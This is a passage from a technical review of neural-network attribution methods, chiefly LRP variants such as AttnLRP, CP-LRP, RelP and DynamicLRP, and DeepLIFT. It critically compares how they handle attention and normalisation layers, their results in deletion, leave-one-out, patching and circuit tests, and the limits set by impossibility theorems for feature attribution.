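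Achtibat and colleagues defend the constant by pointing out that a softmax with N inputs outputs 1/N for each even when all its inputs are zero, so part of every attention weight doesn't come from the scores. This is a fair reason to withhold relevance from the scores, but it doesn't explain why the values should lose relevance. If both values in the example were 5, the output would be 5 however the position divided its attention, and the rule would correctly give both scores zero relevance. But it would give the values only 2.5 in total and assign the other 2.5 to the constant.

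Earlier versions of LRP for transformers conserved total relevance. Some passed each attention weight's relevance to its score, while another divided the constant's relevance equally among the scores. Both methods can give relevance to a score of zero, which causes the same division by zero as a half-open gate. When Achtibat and colleagues explained a language model's answer to a question about Mount Everest, these methods produced relevances with magnitudes up to about 10¹⁵. With AttnLRP and CP-LRP, the relevances stayed between −4 and 4.

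DeepLIFT can avoid the leftover because it works with differences from a reference. If the reference has two scores of 0 and two values of 0, its attention weights are both 1/2. The averaging rule for products then gives the first value 4 × (3/4 + 1/2)/2 = 2.5 and the second 8 × (1/4 + 1/2)/2 = 3. The changes in the two attention weights contribute 0.5 and −1. Only the first score differs from the reference, so it gets their sum, −0.5. The contributions total 5, with no constant left over.

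### Layer normalisation

Transformers rescale each token's list of numbers many times on the way to the output. RMSNorm, a simple version, divides each number by the root mean square of the list:

yⱼ = xⱼ / g(x), with g(x) = √(mean of the squares + ε)

RMSNorm divides its input by the root mean square, with a tiny number ε in the denominator to prevent division by zero. It then multiplies the result by a learned constant, which poses no difficulty for LRP. Layer normalisation also subtracts the mean before dividing by the standard deviation.

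Take the list (1, 7). The mean square is 25, so g is 5 and the outputs are 0.2 and 1.4. Suppose that the next layer adds them, which gives 1.6. Doubling both inputs also doubles g, so the sum stays at 1.6. The gradient×input scores must therefore cancel, and they come out as 0.168 and −0.168. In general, if we linearise layer normalisation at the actual input, a fraction

variance / (variance + ε)

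of the relevance disappears into a constant. With a variance of 1 and ε = 10⁻⁶, that is 99.9999 per cent. This explains the zero totals that *HiLRP* found when its special rule missed a normalisation layer.

Ali and colleagues avoid the loss by holding g constant. The layer is then an ordinary multiplication by 1/5, and the two inputs get relevance of 0.2 and 1.4. AttnLRP uses the same rule, which Achtibat and colleagues derive by expanding the function around an input of zero. The derivation adds little support, because g is √ε = 0.001 at zero, so the tangent gives outputs of 1,000 and 7,000 instead of 0.2 and 1.4. This error leaves the rule unchanged only because each output of the tangent depends on a single input, which gets all the relevance whatever the slope. Sixt and Landgraf object that the choice of expansion point can justify almost any rule, and their objection applies here too.

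Holding g constant also hides an interaction between inputs. When explaining only the first output, the rule attributes all of its 0.2 to the 1 and none to the 7. But without the 7, g would be about 0.71 and the first output would be 1.41. The attribution doesn't show that including the 7 reduces the first output, much as an LSTM gate would.

### How the two methods compare in tests

Achtibat and colleagues tested both methods on several models. For an image transformer and Llama 2, they deleted the inputs from most to least relevant, then in reverse order, and measured the area between the two curves of the model's output. For two models that answer questions about a text, they measured how often the highest-scoring token was in the correct answer. A higher score is better on both measures.

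| Model and task | AttnLRP | CP-LRP | Best method other than LRP |
|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-B-16, ImageNet | 6.19 | 2.53 | 4.71 |
| the same, with the gamma rule in CP-LRP | 6.19 | 6.06 | 4.71 |
| Llama 2 7B, film reviews (IMDB) | 2.50 | 1.72 | 1.61 |
| Llama 2 7B, next word on Wikipedia | 10.93 | 7.85 | 9.79 |
| Mixtral 8x7B, questions (SQuAD v2) | 0.96 | 0.50 | 0.91 |
| Flan-T5-XL, questions (SQuAD v2) | 0.94 | 0.91 | 0.94 |

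On the image transformer, the treatment of attention makes little difference. Replacing the epsilon rule with the gamma rule in the linear layers raises CP-LRP's score from 2.53 to 6.06, and then switching to AttnLRP adds only 0.13. Achtibat and colleagues recommend skipping the softmax for image transformers when speed is a priority. They saw strong gradient noise in image transformers but none in language models, so they used the gamma rule only for images. The user has to tune γ for each model and dataset.

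The largest gap is on Mixtral. This model uses a softmax to route each token to some of its expert subnetworks, and its feed-forward layers multiply one activation by another. Achtibat and colleagues attribute CP-LRP's low score to these extra nonlinear parts. If they are right, the gap is weak evidence about how well the methods handle attention. The two methods are only 0.03 apart on Flan-T5-XL, whose attention layers are standard.

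Using leave-one-out, You and colleagues reached a different conclusion. They used two published versions of the language model BERT-base, one trained to classify the sentiment of single sentences (SST) and the other that of whole film reviews (IMDB). They masked one token at a time and correlated the change in the logit with each method's scores. They also ran the deletion test in both orders.

| Dataset and method | Correlation with leave-one-out | Difference between the deletion curves |
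|---|---|---|
| SST, AttnLRP | 0.22 | 0.83 |
| SST, CP-LRP | 0.52 | 0.79 |
| SST, leave-one-out | 1 | 0.78 |
| IMDB, AttnLRP | 0.25 | 6.36 |
| IMDB, CP-LRP | 0.26 | 6.75 |
| IMDB, leave-one-out | 1 | 3.14 |

CP-LRP agrees with leave-one-out much better than AttnLRP does on single sentences, but the two methods are practically tied on reviews. You et al. say that CP-LRP lags behind AttnLRP in deletion tests, but their figures show this only on SST, where the gap is 0.04, while CP-LRP does better on IMDB.

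Leave-one-out does worse than both LRP methods in the deletion test, and on IMDB its score is less than half of either of theirs. This may be because many words in a long review usually express the same opinion, so removing one of them changes the output little, as in the saturated network. Agreement with leave-one-out is therefore a doubtful way to judge attribution methods on long texts.

Another difficulty in the two-token example is that both CP-LRP and AttnLRP give the first token a positive score even though masking it raises the output. CP-LRP's scores of 3 and 2 match the leave-one-out scores we would get by setting one value at a time to zero and keeping the attention weights fixed. AttnLRP, counting each token's value and key, gives 1.29 and 1. But masking a token redistributes its attention. Without the first token, the second gets a weight of 1 and the output rises from 5 to 8,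 so the first token's leave-one-out score is −3. Without the second token, the output falls to 4, so the second token's score is 1.

You et al. suggest two reasons for AttnLRP's weaker agreement. The first is that a softmax produces uniform weights when all its inputs are zero, and LRP then spreads relevance evenly over the inputs. This doesn't fit the formula, which assigns no relevance to a score of zero. The second reason is more convincing, namely that the tangent describes small changes in the scores, whereas removing a token is a large change.

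### Which layers cause the disagreement

To locate the problem, You and colleagues switched off the softmax rule in some of BERT's twelve layers, sending all the relevance there through the values, and kept AttnLRP in the rest. On SST, switching it off in layer 10 alone raised the correlation with leave-one-out from 0.22 to 0.32, the largest gain from any single layer. Switching it off in the last six layers raised the correlation to 0.55, slightly higher than the 0.52 from switching it off in every layer. Switching it off in the first six layers raised it only to 0.29.

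They conclude that the softmax rule does the most harm in the middle and late layers. On IMDB, however, switching it off in the last two layers lowered the correlation from 0.25 to 0.20. The highest correlation, 0.30, came from switching it off in the first seven, eight or nine layers and keeping it in the layers above.

In the same experiment, the difference between the deletion curves on SST was 0.68 with the rule off in the first eight layers and 0.95 with the rule on only in the first two. The gap of 0.04 between AttnLRP and CP-LRP is too small by comparison to favour either. A mixture of the two may work better than either alone, but a user would have to choose the layers on one set of texts and confirm the choice on another.

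For now, the choice between CP-LRP and AttnLRP depends mainly on the purpose. CP-LRP is simpler and keeps the relevance in the values, so it is a reasonable default for scoring input tokens in a standard transformer. Relevance scores for queries and keys require AttnLRP or a similar method, and anyone who uses one should report how much of the total relevance the softmax constants absorb.

### Relevance for positions

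Attention on its own ignores the order of the tokens, so transformers add information about position. Older language models and many image transformers add positional embeddings to the tokens before the first layer. In *Revisiting LRP* (2025), Bakish and colleagues measured relevance in DeiT and showed that a heatmap of the tokens alone can leave out a sizeable share of it.

Adding the relevance of each position to that of its token restores the total. But the combined score no longer distinguishes a word that mattered for its meaning from one that mattered for its place in the sentence, so it is better to keep both numbers.

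Many recent language models instead use rotary encodings, which rotate each query and key by an angle that depends on the token's position and leave the values unchanged. CP-LRP sends no relevance to queries and keys, so it can't capture the effect of position there. AttnLRP does send relevance to them, but it treats the rotation as multiplication by constant weights, so all the relevance goes to the content of the query or key and none to the position. This happens even if the model attended to a token only because it was the previous one. Assigning relevance to position in these models requires an additional rule that treats the angle as an input.

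### From layers to single operations

Most LRP software attaches a rule to each type of layer, so a new architecture usually needs new code. In *Always Keep Your Promises*, Lee and Millan Arias (2025) instead define rules for elementary operations, such as additions and matrix products. Their program, DynamicLRP, follows the graph of operations that PyTorch records to calculate gradients, and has rules for 47 of these operations.

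The main obstacle is that PyTorch stores only the values needed to compute gradients. The derivative of a + b is 1 with respect to both terms, so the graph keeps neither a nor b, but LRP needs both to divide the relevance between them. DynamicLRP postpones the division and continues down the graph until it finds an operation with stored values. It then recalculates a and b from those values and completes the division. The running time grows with network size at the same rate as for an ordinary backward pass.

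Lee and Millan Arias illustrate the addition rule by splitting relevance in proportion to absolute values, as Otsuki and colleagues did for residual connections. Transformers have residual connections around every attention and feed-forward block, so the sign errors from this split can affect scores throughout the network.

DynamicLRP had a rule for 31,440 of the 31,465 operations in 15 models. These include Llama 3.2 1B, Qwen3 0.6B, the speech model Whisper-small and Mamba-130m, which uses a different mechanism instead of attention. This coverage means that the program can produce scores for these models, but doesn't establish that the scores are faithful. Lee and Millan Arias tested faithfulness on only four models, the largest with 780 million parameters:

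- On questions from SQuAD v2, the highest-scoring token was inside the correct answer for 93.7 per cent of examples with RoBERTa-large and 95.1 per cent with Flan-T5-large.
- On the image transformer ViT-B-16, DynamicLRP and AttnLRP both scored 1.46 in a deletion test like the one above. DynamicLRP was faster, with 9.7 explanations per second against 6.0, but used 1.6 GB of memory against 0.96 GB.
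- On the convolutional network VGG-16, it scored 1.77 against 1.69 for Zennit, but was slower and used more memory.

The tie on the image transformer is little evidence about the softmax rule, because DynamicLRP skipped the softmax in that test. It also used γ = 130 in the single convolutional layer, which is almost the z-plus rule, and γ = 0.001 in the linear layers, which is almost LRP-0. So although DynamicLRP runs on any architecture, the user still has to choose the rules.

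LRP on transformers takes less computation than methods that remove tokens. According to Achtibat and colleagues, an explanation takes two forward passes and one backward pass if the program recomputes activations to save memory, and memory use then grows with the square root of the number of layers. Removing tokens one at a time takes 1,000 forward passes for a prompt of 1,000 tokens. However, both LRP methods need the model's weights and activations, so outsiders can apply them only to models whose developers publish the weights. Mixtral 8x7B, the largest model in these tests, is small by the standards of 2026.

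## Tests of whether the scores are faithful

An attribution is faithful if its scores match what the network's output depends on. One test is to delete the highest-scoring inputs and see how far the output falls, but the altered inputs may be unlike anything in the training data. Another is to train a network on data with planted evidence and check whether the scores highlight it, but the network may have learned to use something else. Researchers who work on language models increasingly change activations inside the network and compare the effects with the scores, but these changes can put the network in a state that no real input produces.

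### Deleting inputs in order of score

A deletion test replaces features with a neutral value, starting with the highest-scoring one, and records the output after each step. A steep fall counts in a method's favour. In the example network, setting x1 to zero leaves the output at 3, and then setting x2 to zero lowers it to 0. The outputs are the same if x2 goes first, so all the methods tie, even those that rank the two inputs in opposite orders. With more features the test separates methods better, but it still uses only the order of the scores, not their sizes.

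Samek, Binder and colleagues (2016) made this the standard test for LRP in *Evaluating the Visualization of What a Deep Neural Network Has Learned*. They replaced 9 × 9 squares of a photograph with random values, up to 100 squares per image, and averaged the fall in the class score over the steps. On three collections of photographs, LRP produced a larger fall than the gradient or deconvolution, an older method for projecting activations back onto the image. But real photographs don't contain squares of random colour, so some of the fall may be caused by the squares themselves.

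Shrikumar and colleagues used a more specific test for DeepLIFT, in which they tried to turn one handwritten digit into another by erasing pixels. They first trained a convolutional network to classify the digits with 99.2 per cent accuracy. To turn an 8 into a 3, for example, they scored every pixel for both classes and subtracted the score for 3 from the score for 8. They then erased up to 157 pixels, a fifth of the image, starting with the largest positive difference. They measured the change in the log-odds between the two classes on 1,000 images.

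DeepLIFT with RevealCancel did best. Using Rescale in some layers made the results worse. Guided backpropagation did poorly, perhaps because it discards negative gradients. Integrated gradients did about as well as gradient×input, and Shrikumar and colleagues infer from this that saturation and thresholds cause few problems on these digits. The test therefore provides little evidence about the two faults of the gradient that DeepLIFT was designed to fix.

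Erasing is also less artificial here than in photographs, because an erased pixel takes the colour of the background, and an 8 with its left strokes missing looks like a 3. Erasing to black also helps methods that use a black reference, since the test then measures the same change that they explain. The section on references describes the same effect in deletion tests on photographs and tabular data.

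### Sensitivity-n

Deleting features one after another mixes up how much a feature matters alone with how much it matters in a group. Ancona and colleagues saw this with a picture of a handwritten zero. Deleting the pixels chosen by leave-one-out lowered the output faster at first, but after about 20 deletions, the pixels chosen by integrated gradients had lowered it more. The integrated gradients heatmap marked the empty centre of the zero, where no pixel matters much alone but many matter together.

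They turned this into a test called Sensitivity-n. An attribution satisfies it for a given n if, for every group S of n features,

Σ_{i∈S} Rᵢ = f(x) − f(x with the features in S set to zero)

When n = 1, this equation defines leave-one-out, and when n is the total number of features, it is completeness with a zero reference. There are too many groups to check them all, so Ancona and colleagues drew 100 random groups of each size, from one feature up to about 80 per cent of the features, and calculated the correlation between the two sides of the equation. They averaged the correlation over 1,000 inputs for each dataset. Unlike a deletion curve, this test uses the sizes of the scores, but the correlation stays the same if every score is too large by the same factor.

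The models included small digit classifiers, the large image classifier Inception V3, and two networks for film reviews. Leave-one-out had the highest correlation for small groups of features, but its correlation fell steadily as the groups grew. Ancona and colleagues recommend integrated gradients, DeepLIFT or LRP for studying the joint effect of many features. Rescale did poorly on an LSTM, and the epsilon rule did poorly on networks with sigmoid or softplus units, for the reasons given earlier.

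On a simple network for film reviews, every method scored almost perfectly at almost every group size because the network behaved nearly linearly. On Inception V3, all the backward methods were poor at predicting even the sign of an effect. A method's good result on a small model is therefore weak evidence that it will do well on a large one.

### Data with planted evidence

Shrikumar and colleagues also built data in which they knew which parts of the input mattered, so that they could test the scores without relying on the model's reaction to damaged inputs. They generated random DNA sequences of 200 letters and inserted up to three copies of the motifs of two proteins, GATA1 and TAL1. The sequences were split equally among those with both motifs, only GATA1, only TAL1 and neither. They trained one network to detect GATA1, TAL1 and sequences containing both, as three separate tasks.

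For each test sequence, "Learning Important Features Through Propagating Activation Differences" takes the five stretches that best match each motif and adds up the scores inside each stretch. A good method should give TAL1 matches high scores on the TAL1 task, with stronger matches scoring higher, and low scores on the GATA1 task. On the task that needs both motifs, each motif should score more when the other is present.

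On that task, gradient×input, integrated gradients and Rescale sometimes gave a strong TAL1 match a score of zero or less in sequences containing both motifs. Using RevealCancel in the fully connected layer corrected this. The theory predicts this result because the task resembles the minimum function, where both inputs are necessary but Rescale credits only one. Guided backpropagation multiplied by the input missed none of these matches, but it also gave TAL1 positive scores on the GATA1 task. Gradient×input scores jumped once a match passed a certain strength and barely changed for stronger matches, which is another example of the threshold problem.

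RevealCancel helped near the output in both experiments. Their results differed for the convolutional layers, where Rescale gave less noise on DNA.

CLEVR-XAI, by Arras, Osman and Samek, tests the scores on images of rendered scenes, where the program that draws a scene can also mark the pixels of the objects that a question is about. One measure is the share of the total relevance that falls on the marked pixels. The other takes the K highest-scoring pixels, where K is the number of marked pixels, and counts how many of them are marked. LRP with the z-plus and z-B rules did best of the ten methods compared.

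Both experiments assume that an accurate network relies on the evidence the task requires. This is reasonable, but a network might rule out other objects before answering, and relevance on those objects would then count as an error. A heatmap can also highlight the right region without explaining the answer, as Sixt and Landgraf showed for z-plus on this kind of network.

LRP performed best on the early tests that its developers helped to design, and DeepLIFT performed best on the two that its own developers designed. Each method's best-known successes therefore come from tests built around the problems it was meant to solve, though this doesn't make the results wrong.

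### A classifier that relied on a copyright tag

The most practical reason to want faithful scores is that they can show when a model is right for the wrong reason. In the best-known case, *Analyzing Classifiers* explained the predictions of a Fisher vector classifier, an older type of image model, on Pascal VOC photographs. For the class "horse", much of the relevance fell on a small copyright tag in a lower corner. About a fifth of the horse photographs had such a tag, so the classifier could do well on test images from the same collection by detecting it.

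Lapuschkin and colleagues (2019) edited pictures to confirm what a heatmap had suggested, that a classifier was relying on a tag to recognise horses. When they removed the tag from a photograph of a horse, the classifier no longer recognised the horse. When they added the tag to a picture of a car, it predicted "horse". Similarly, after DeepLIFT scores pointed to the enzyme's cutting preferences, ChromBPNet's developers confirmed them with a second model.

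The tag was easy to find because it was in one place and had nothing to do with horses. A cue such as overall brightness would spread its relevance over the whole image, and few people would recognise it in a heatmap.

### Activation patching and RelP

Language model researchers often want scores for internal components, such as attention heads or single neurons, and these scores can be tested more directly than scores for inputs. In activation patching, researchers run the model on two prompts and copy one component's activation from the second run into the first. The change in the output is the component's causal effect on the difference between the two prompts' outputs. Patching is less artificial than setting a component to zero, because the copied activation comes from a real prompt. But it needs a separate forward pass for every component, and a large model has hundreds of thousands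 of neurons.

Attribution patching estimates all the effects at once. For a component with activation a on the original prompt and a′ on the other, the estimate is

(a′ − a) · ∂L/∂a

where L is the output being explained, often a difference between two logits. For a component with many activations, the products are added up. This takes two forward passes and one backward pass, but it relies on the gradient, with the problems described in earlier sections.

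*RelP* (Jafari, Eberle and colleagues, 2025) keeps the formula but replaces the gradient with an LRP coefficient, the number an activation must be multiplied by to give its relevance. Like DeepLIFT, the method multiplies a difference between two inputs by a modified derivative. DeepLIFT calculates its multipliers from both runs, whereas RelP takes its coefficients from the original run alone.

Most of the rules are the ones used in CP-LRP: the attention weights and the scale of each normalisation layer count as constants. A small example shows why the second of these matters. Take the list (1, 7) from the previous section, which RMSNorm divides by 5 to give 0.2 and 1.4. On the other prompt, let the list be (7, 1), which it also divides by 5. Patching the whole list lowers the second output from 1.4 to 0.2, a change of −1.2. The derivatives of that output are −0.028 and 0.004, so attribution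 patching predicts

6 × (−0.028) + (−6) × 0.004 = −0.19

With the scale held constant, the coefficients are 0 and 1/5, and the prediction is −6 × 1/5 = −1.2, which is exact.

It is exact because both lists have the same scale. If the patch instead replaces the 7 with 0, the first output rises from 0.2 to 1.41, as in the previous section, but RelP predicts no change. Attribution patching predicts a rise of 0.2, which has the right sign but is far too small.

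Jafari and colleagues tested RelP on indirect object identification, a standard task in this field. The model reads a sentence such as "When Tom and Ann went to the shop, Tom gave a book to" and should continue with "Ann". A second prompt swaps the roles of the two names and is otherwise identical. They correlated each method's estimates with the effects from activation patching, using 100 pairs of prompts and eight models with up to 7 billion parameters.

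For the outputs of the feed-forward layers in GPT-2 Large, the correlation was 0.006 for attribution patching and 0.956 for RelP. The near-zero correlation may come from a few very bad estimates. In GPT-2 Small, the gradient's errors were most visible in the first feed-forward layer and in the residual stream, the running sum to which every layer adds its output. RelP improved the estimates for the outputs of attention layers much less. One likely reason is that it treats attention weights as constants, so it gives a component no credit for changing where a later head attends.

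Swapping two names probably barely changes the scale of the activations, which suits a rule that holds the scale constant. Prompts that differ more in length or content would be a harder test. Jafari and colleagues acknowledge that they used templates, single-word answers and ready-made pairs of prompts.

### Scores for circuits and neurons

A circuit is a small set of components that produces a particular behaviour. To test one, researchers switch off everything outside it by fixing the other components at their average activations, and measure how much of the behaviour remains:

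faithfulness = (L(circuit) − L(nothing)) / (L(whole model) − L(nothing))

A value of 1 means the circuit reproduces the model's result. Researchers also test the model without the circuit, which should score near 0 if the circuit contains everything that matters.

Jafari and colleagues looked for circuits that make a verb agree with its subject in Pythia-70M, a very small language model. They built the circuits from features of sparse autoencoders, which are separate networks trained to rewrite a model's activations as combinations of a few recognisable patterns. With RelP, they found circuits about as faithful as those from integrated gradients with ten steps, using a fraction of the computation. About 100 features accounted for most of the behaviour, while it took roughly 1,500 neurons to account for half.

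That gap is a common argument for training autoencoders. Arora, Wu and colleagues dispute it in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (2026). For some of the circuits that others had analysed with autoencoders, Arora, Wu and colleagues recovered circuits of similar sparsity from feed-forward neurons, according to Ernst, Linhardt and colleagues in *Distributed Sparse Interventions in Language Models* (2026). If this holds generally, researchers could apply LRP-style scores to a model's own neurons without training anything extra.

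*How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026) uses the replacement rules of Arora and colleagues for its version of RelP. These rules treat attention weights and normalisation scales as constants and split products in the feed-forward layers equally. The paper copies activations from a clean prompt into a corrupted one and calculates the coefficients on the corrupted prompt. These differ from the coefficients on the clean prompt, so a circuit can depend on the direction of the patch as well as on the propagation rules.

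Ernst and colleagues used LRP coefficients for a different purpose, to choose neurons inside attention heads that make a model perform a task without any examples in the prompt. They tested 12 tasks on three models. One of their comparisons isolates the coefficients, since it picks the neurons once, by either LRP or the plain gradient, and then changes them all by a common factor. Averaged within two groups of tasks and at two set sizes, this gives 12 results:

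- LRP was more accurate in seven and the gradient in five.
- LRP's largest gain was 20 percentage points, and its largest loss was 6.

Ernst and colleagues call LRP's contribution consistent. This is an overstatement, since gains outnumbered losses only seven to five, though the gains were larger. They also found that some of the neurons with the largest predicted benefit lowered the logit of the correct answer when changed one at a time. Refining the selection step by step, while accounting for interactions between neurons, helped far more. With 64 neurons, this refinement brought average accuracy to between 86 and 98 per cent, compared with 53 to 74 per cent for LRP's initial selection.

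In *CRANE*, Le and Li (2026) used AttnLRP to look for neurons that serve one language in Llama 2 7B. They calculated each neuron's relevance on many texts in English, Chinese and Vietnamese, and selected neurons whose relevance was concentrated in a few extreme values for one language but not for the others. They then set those neurons to zero and ran a test in each language. The table gives the percentage of correct answers.

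| Neurons set to zero | English | Chinese | Vietnamese |
|---|---|---|---|
| none | 45.8 | 34.7 | 37.2 |
| selected for English | 34.8 | 28.0 | 28.1 |
| selected for Chinese | 43.7 | 33.1 | 33.4 |
| selected for Vietnamese | 35.2 | 28.2 | 22.3 |
| random, as many as for Chinese | 43.8 | 31.7 | 36.0 |
| random, as many as for Vietnamese | 44.9 | 32.7 | 36.0 |

Removing the Vietnamese neurons lowers the Vietnamese result by 15 points, while removing random neurons lowers it by about one, so the Vietnamese neurons clearly matter. But removing them also lowers the English result by 11 points, so they are much less specific to Vietnamese than their selection implies. The method fails for Chinese, because removing the Chinese neurons lowers the Chinese result less than removing random neurons does, and lowers the Vietnamese result more than the Chinese one. Le and Li nevertheless write that their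 method beats random selection for every language.

AttnLRP may not have caused the failure. The selection rule uses the shape of each neuron's relevance distribution and ignores the size of the relevance. Le and Li did not try the same rule with gradients. They compared it with an activation-based method, which had almost no effect on any language. The experiment shows that relevance can help identify neurons that matter, but it can't separate the quality of the scores from that of the selection rule.

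### How rankings change between tests

Disagreements between tests are easiest to see when one study runs several of them. *Layer-wise Target Propagation* (Jantsch, Koh and colleagues, 2026) takes the direction that raises the correct token's logit and propagates it backwards through the model, using the same tangent approximation of the softmax as AttnLRP. In an attention layer, half of the result goes to the values and a quarter each to the queries and keys.

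The method labelled LTP in the table was tested on Llama 3.1 8B in two ways. Disruption sets the tokens scored as most important to zero, so a lower probability for the correct answer is better. Recovery sets all the other tokens to zero, so a higher probability is better. The numbers in the table summarise how this probability changes as more tokens are selected as important.

| Method | Facts: disruption | Facts: recovery | Questions: disruption | Questions: recovery | Reviews: disruption | Reviews: recovery |
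|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LTP | 5.8 | 33.9 | 17.7 | 92.5 | 69.3 | 99.5 |
| attention weights, last layer | 5.3 | 24.8 | 22.0 | 82.0 | 79.7 | 91.6 |
| attention weights, average | 6.6 | 25.8 | 17.1 | 89.5 | 79.9 | 91.4 |
| integrated gradients | 9.9 | 24.5 | 17.9 | 79.5 | 81.3 | 92.4 |
| gradient×input | 12.6 | 21.3 | 34.1 | 63.2 | 82.7 | 84.3 |
| random order | 14.2 | 22.8 | 50.6 | 52.4 | 84.4 | 85.9 |

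LTP has the best recovery on all three datasets, but plain attention weights have slightly better disruption on facts and questions. Gradient×input does better than a random order at disruption on all three datasets, but worse at recovery on facts and reviews. Disruption and recovery measure different things, because a token can be necessary for an answer without being enough to produce it.

The ranking of methods also changes when Jantsch and colleagues score heads and neurons instead of tokens. On facts, LTP is well ahead of all its rivals. On indirect object identification, its total of 86.9 is below the 92.9 from ranking attention heads by the size of their activations, and only slightly above attribution patching's 84.4. LTP was most accurate for tokens when the values and other content paths got 50 to 70 per cent of the weight, but for heads and neurons the best share was about 20 per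 cent.

These tests set components to zero, which may create states the model never enters. Jantsch and colleagues therefore compared their scores for all 1,024 attention heads with activation patching on 200 prompts. The correlation was 0.80, and the two methods shared 14 of their top 20 heads. The rank correlation was only 0.39, because about 900 heads have almost no effect and their order is mostly noise. Among the heads that do have an effect, it was 0.905. The scores are therefore useful for finding the few heads that matter, but not for ranking the rest.

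LTP's speed advantage is clearer. It took 129 seconds on the questions, while activation patching took 5,371. But the main comparisons leave out AttnLRP and RelP, the LRP methods LTP most resembles, so they don't show whether it improves on them.

Plain gradients and gradient×input do badly on large models, whether researchers delete pixels, delete tokens or patch activations, and LRP-style rules usually do better. Rankings of closely related methods vary much more between tests. Binder and colleagues found that randomisation and deletion tests rank methods differently, and in the experiments by You and colleagues, whether AttnLRP or CP-LRP did better depended on the dataset and the measure. A user choosing between two LRP rules should therefore run the test that matches the intended use, on the model in question.

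### What the impossibility theorems cover

Better tests can't remove every limit. As the opening section noted, Ancona and colleagues proved that no method in their comparison satisfies Sensitivity-n for every n unless the model behaves linearly. Their theorem covers gradient×input, integrated gradients, LRP with the epsilon rule, DeepLIFT with Rescale, and leave-one-out. But the conflict in the example network, where both scores would have to be 0 and also add up to 3, affects any method that gives one number per feature, including RevealCancel and the other LRP rules.

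In *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*, Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2024) study methods that are both complete and linear, such as integrated gradients and Shapley values. A method is linear if its scores for a sum of two models are the sums of its scores for each model. The paper proves that if the class of models is flexible enough, the scores from these methods can be no better than random guessing for answering some questions about how the model behaves near the input.

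Two functions of a single input show the reason:

f(x) = ReLU(x)

g(x) = 3·ReLU(x) − 4·ReLU(x − 0.5)

Suppose two functions, f and g, are both 0 at x = 0 and 1 at x = 1, but a small increase in x from 1 raises f and lowers g. With a reference of 0, completeness forces the score of x at x = 1 to be 1 for both functions, so we can't tell from the score whether a small increase in x would raise or lower the output.

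Neither LRP nor DeepLIFT fully meets the theorem's conditions. DeepLIFT is complete, but its scores can differ between two networks that compute the same function, so they are not linear in the model as the theorem requires. It still fails on this example because completeness assigns the whole score to the only input. LRP-0 gives x a score of 1 for f and −1 for g, which shows the direction of x's effect. It can do this because its input scores are not complete here, as the bias in g receives the remaining 2. The z-plus rule isn't linear because it drops negative contributions.

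In both functions, a score of 1 correctly describes the change from the reference, which is what DeepLIFT is meant to measure. The theorem doesn't contradict this, but it shows that the score can't be read as a prediction about other changes. Bilodeau and colleagues advise users to state their question first and, where possible, answer it by running the model on altered inputs. For f and g, one extra evaluation at x = 1.1 shows whether the output rises or falls.
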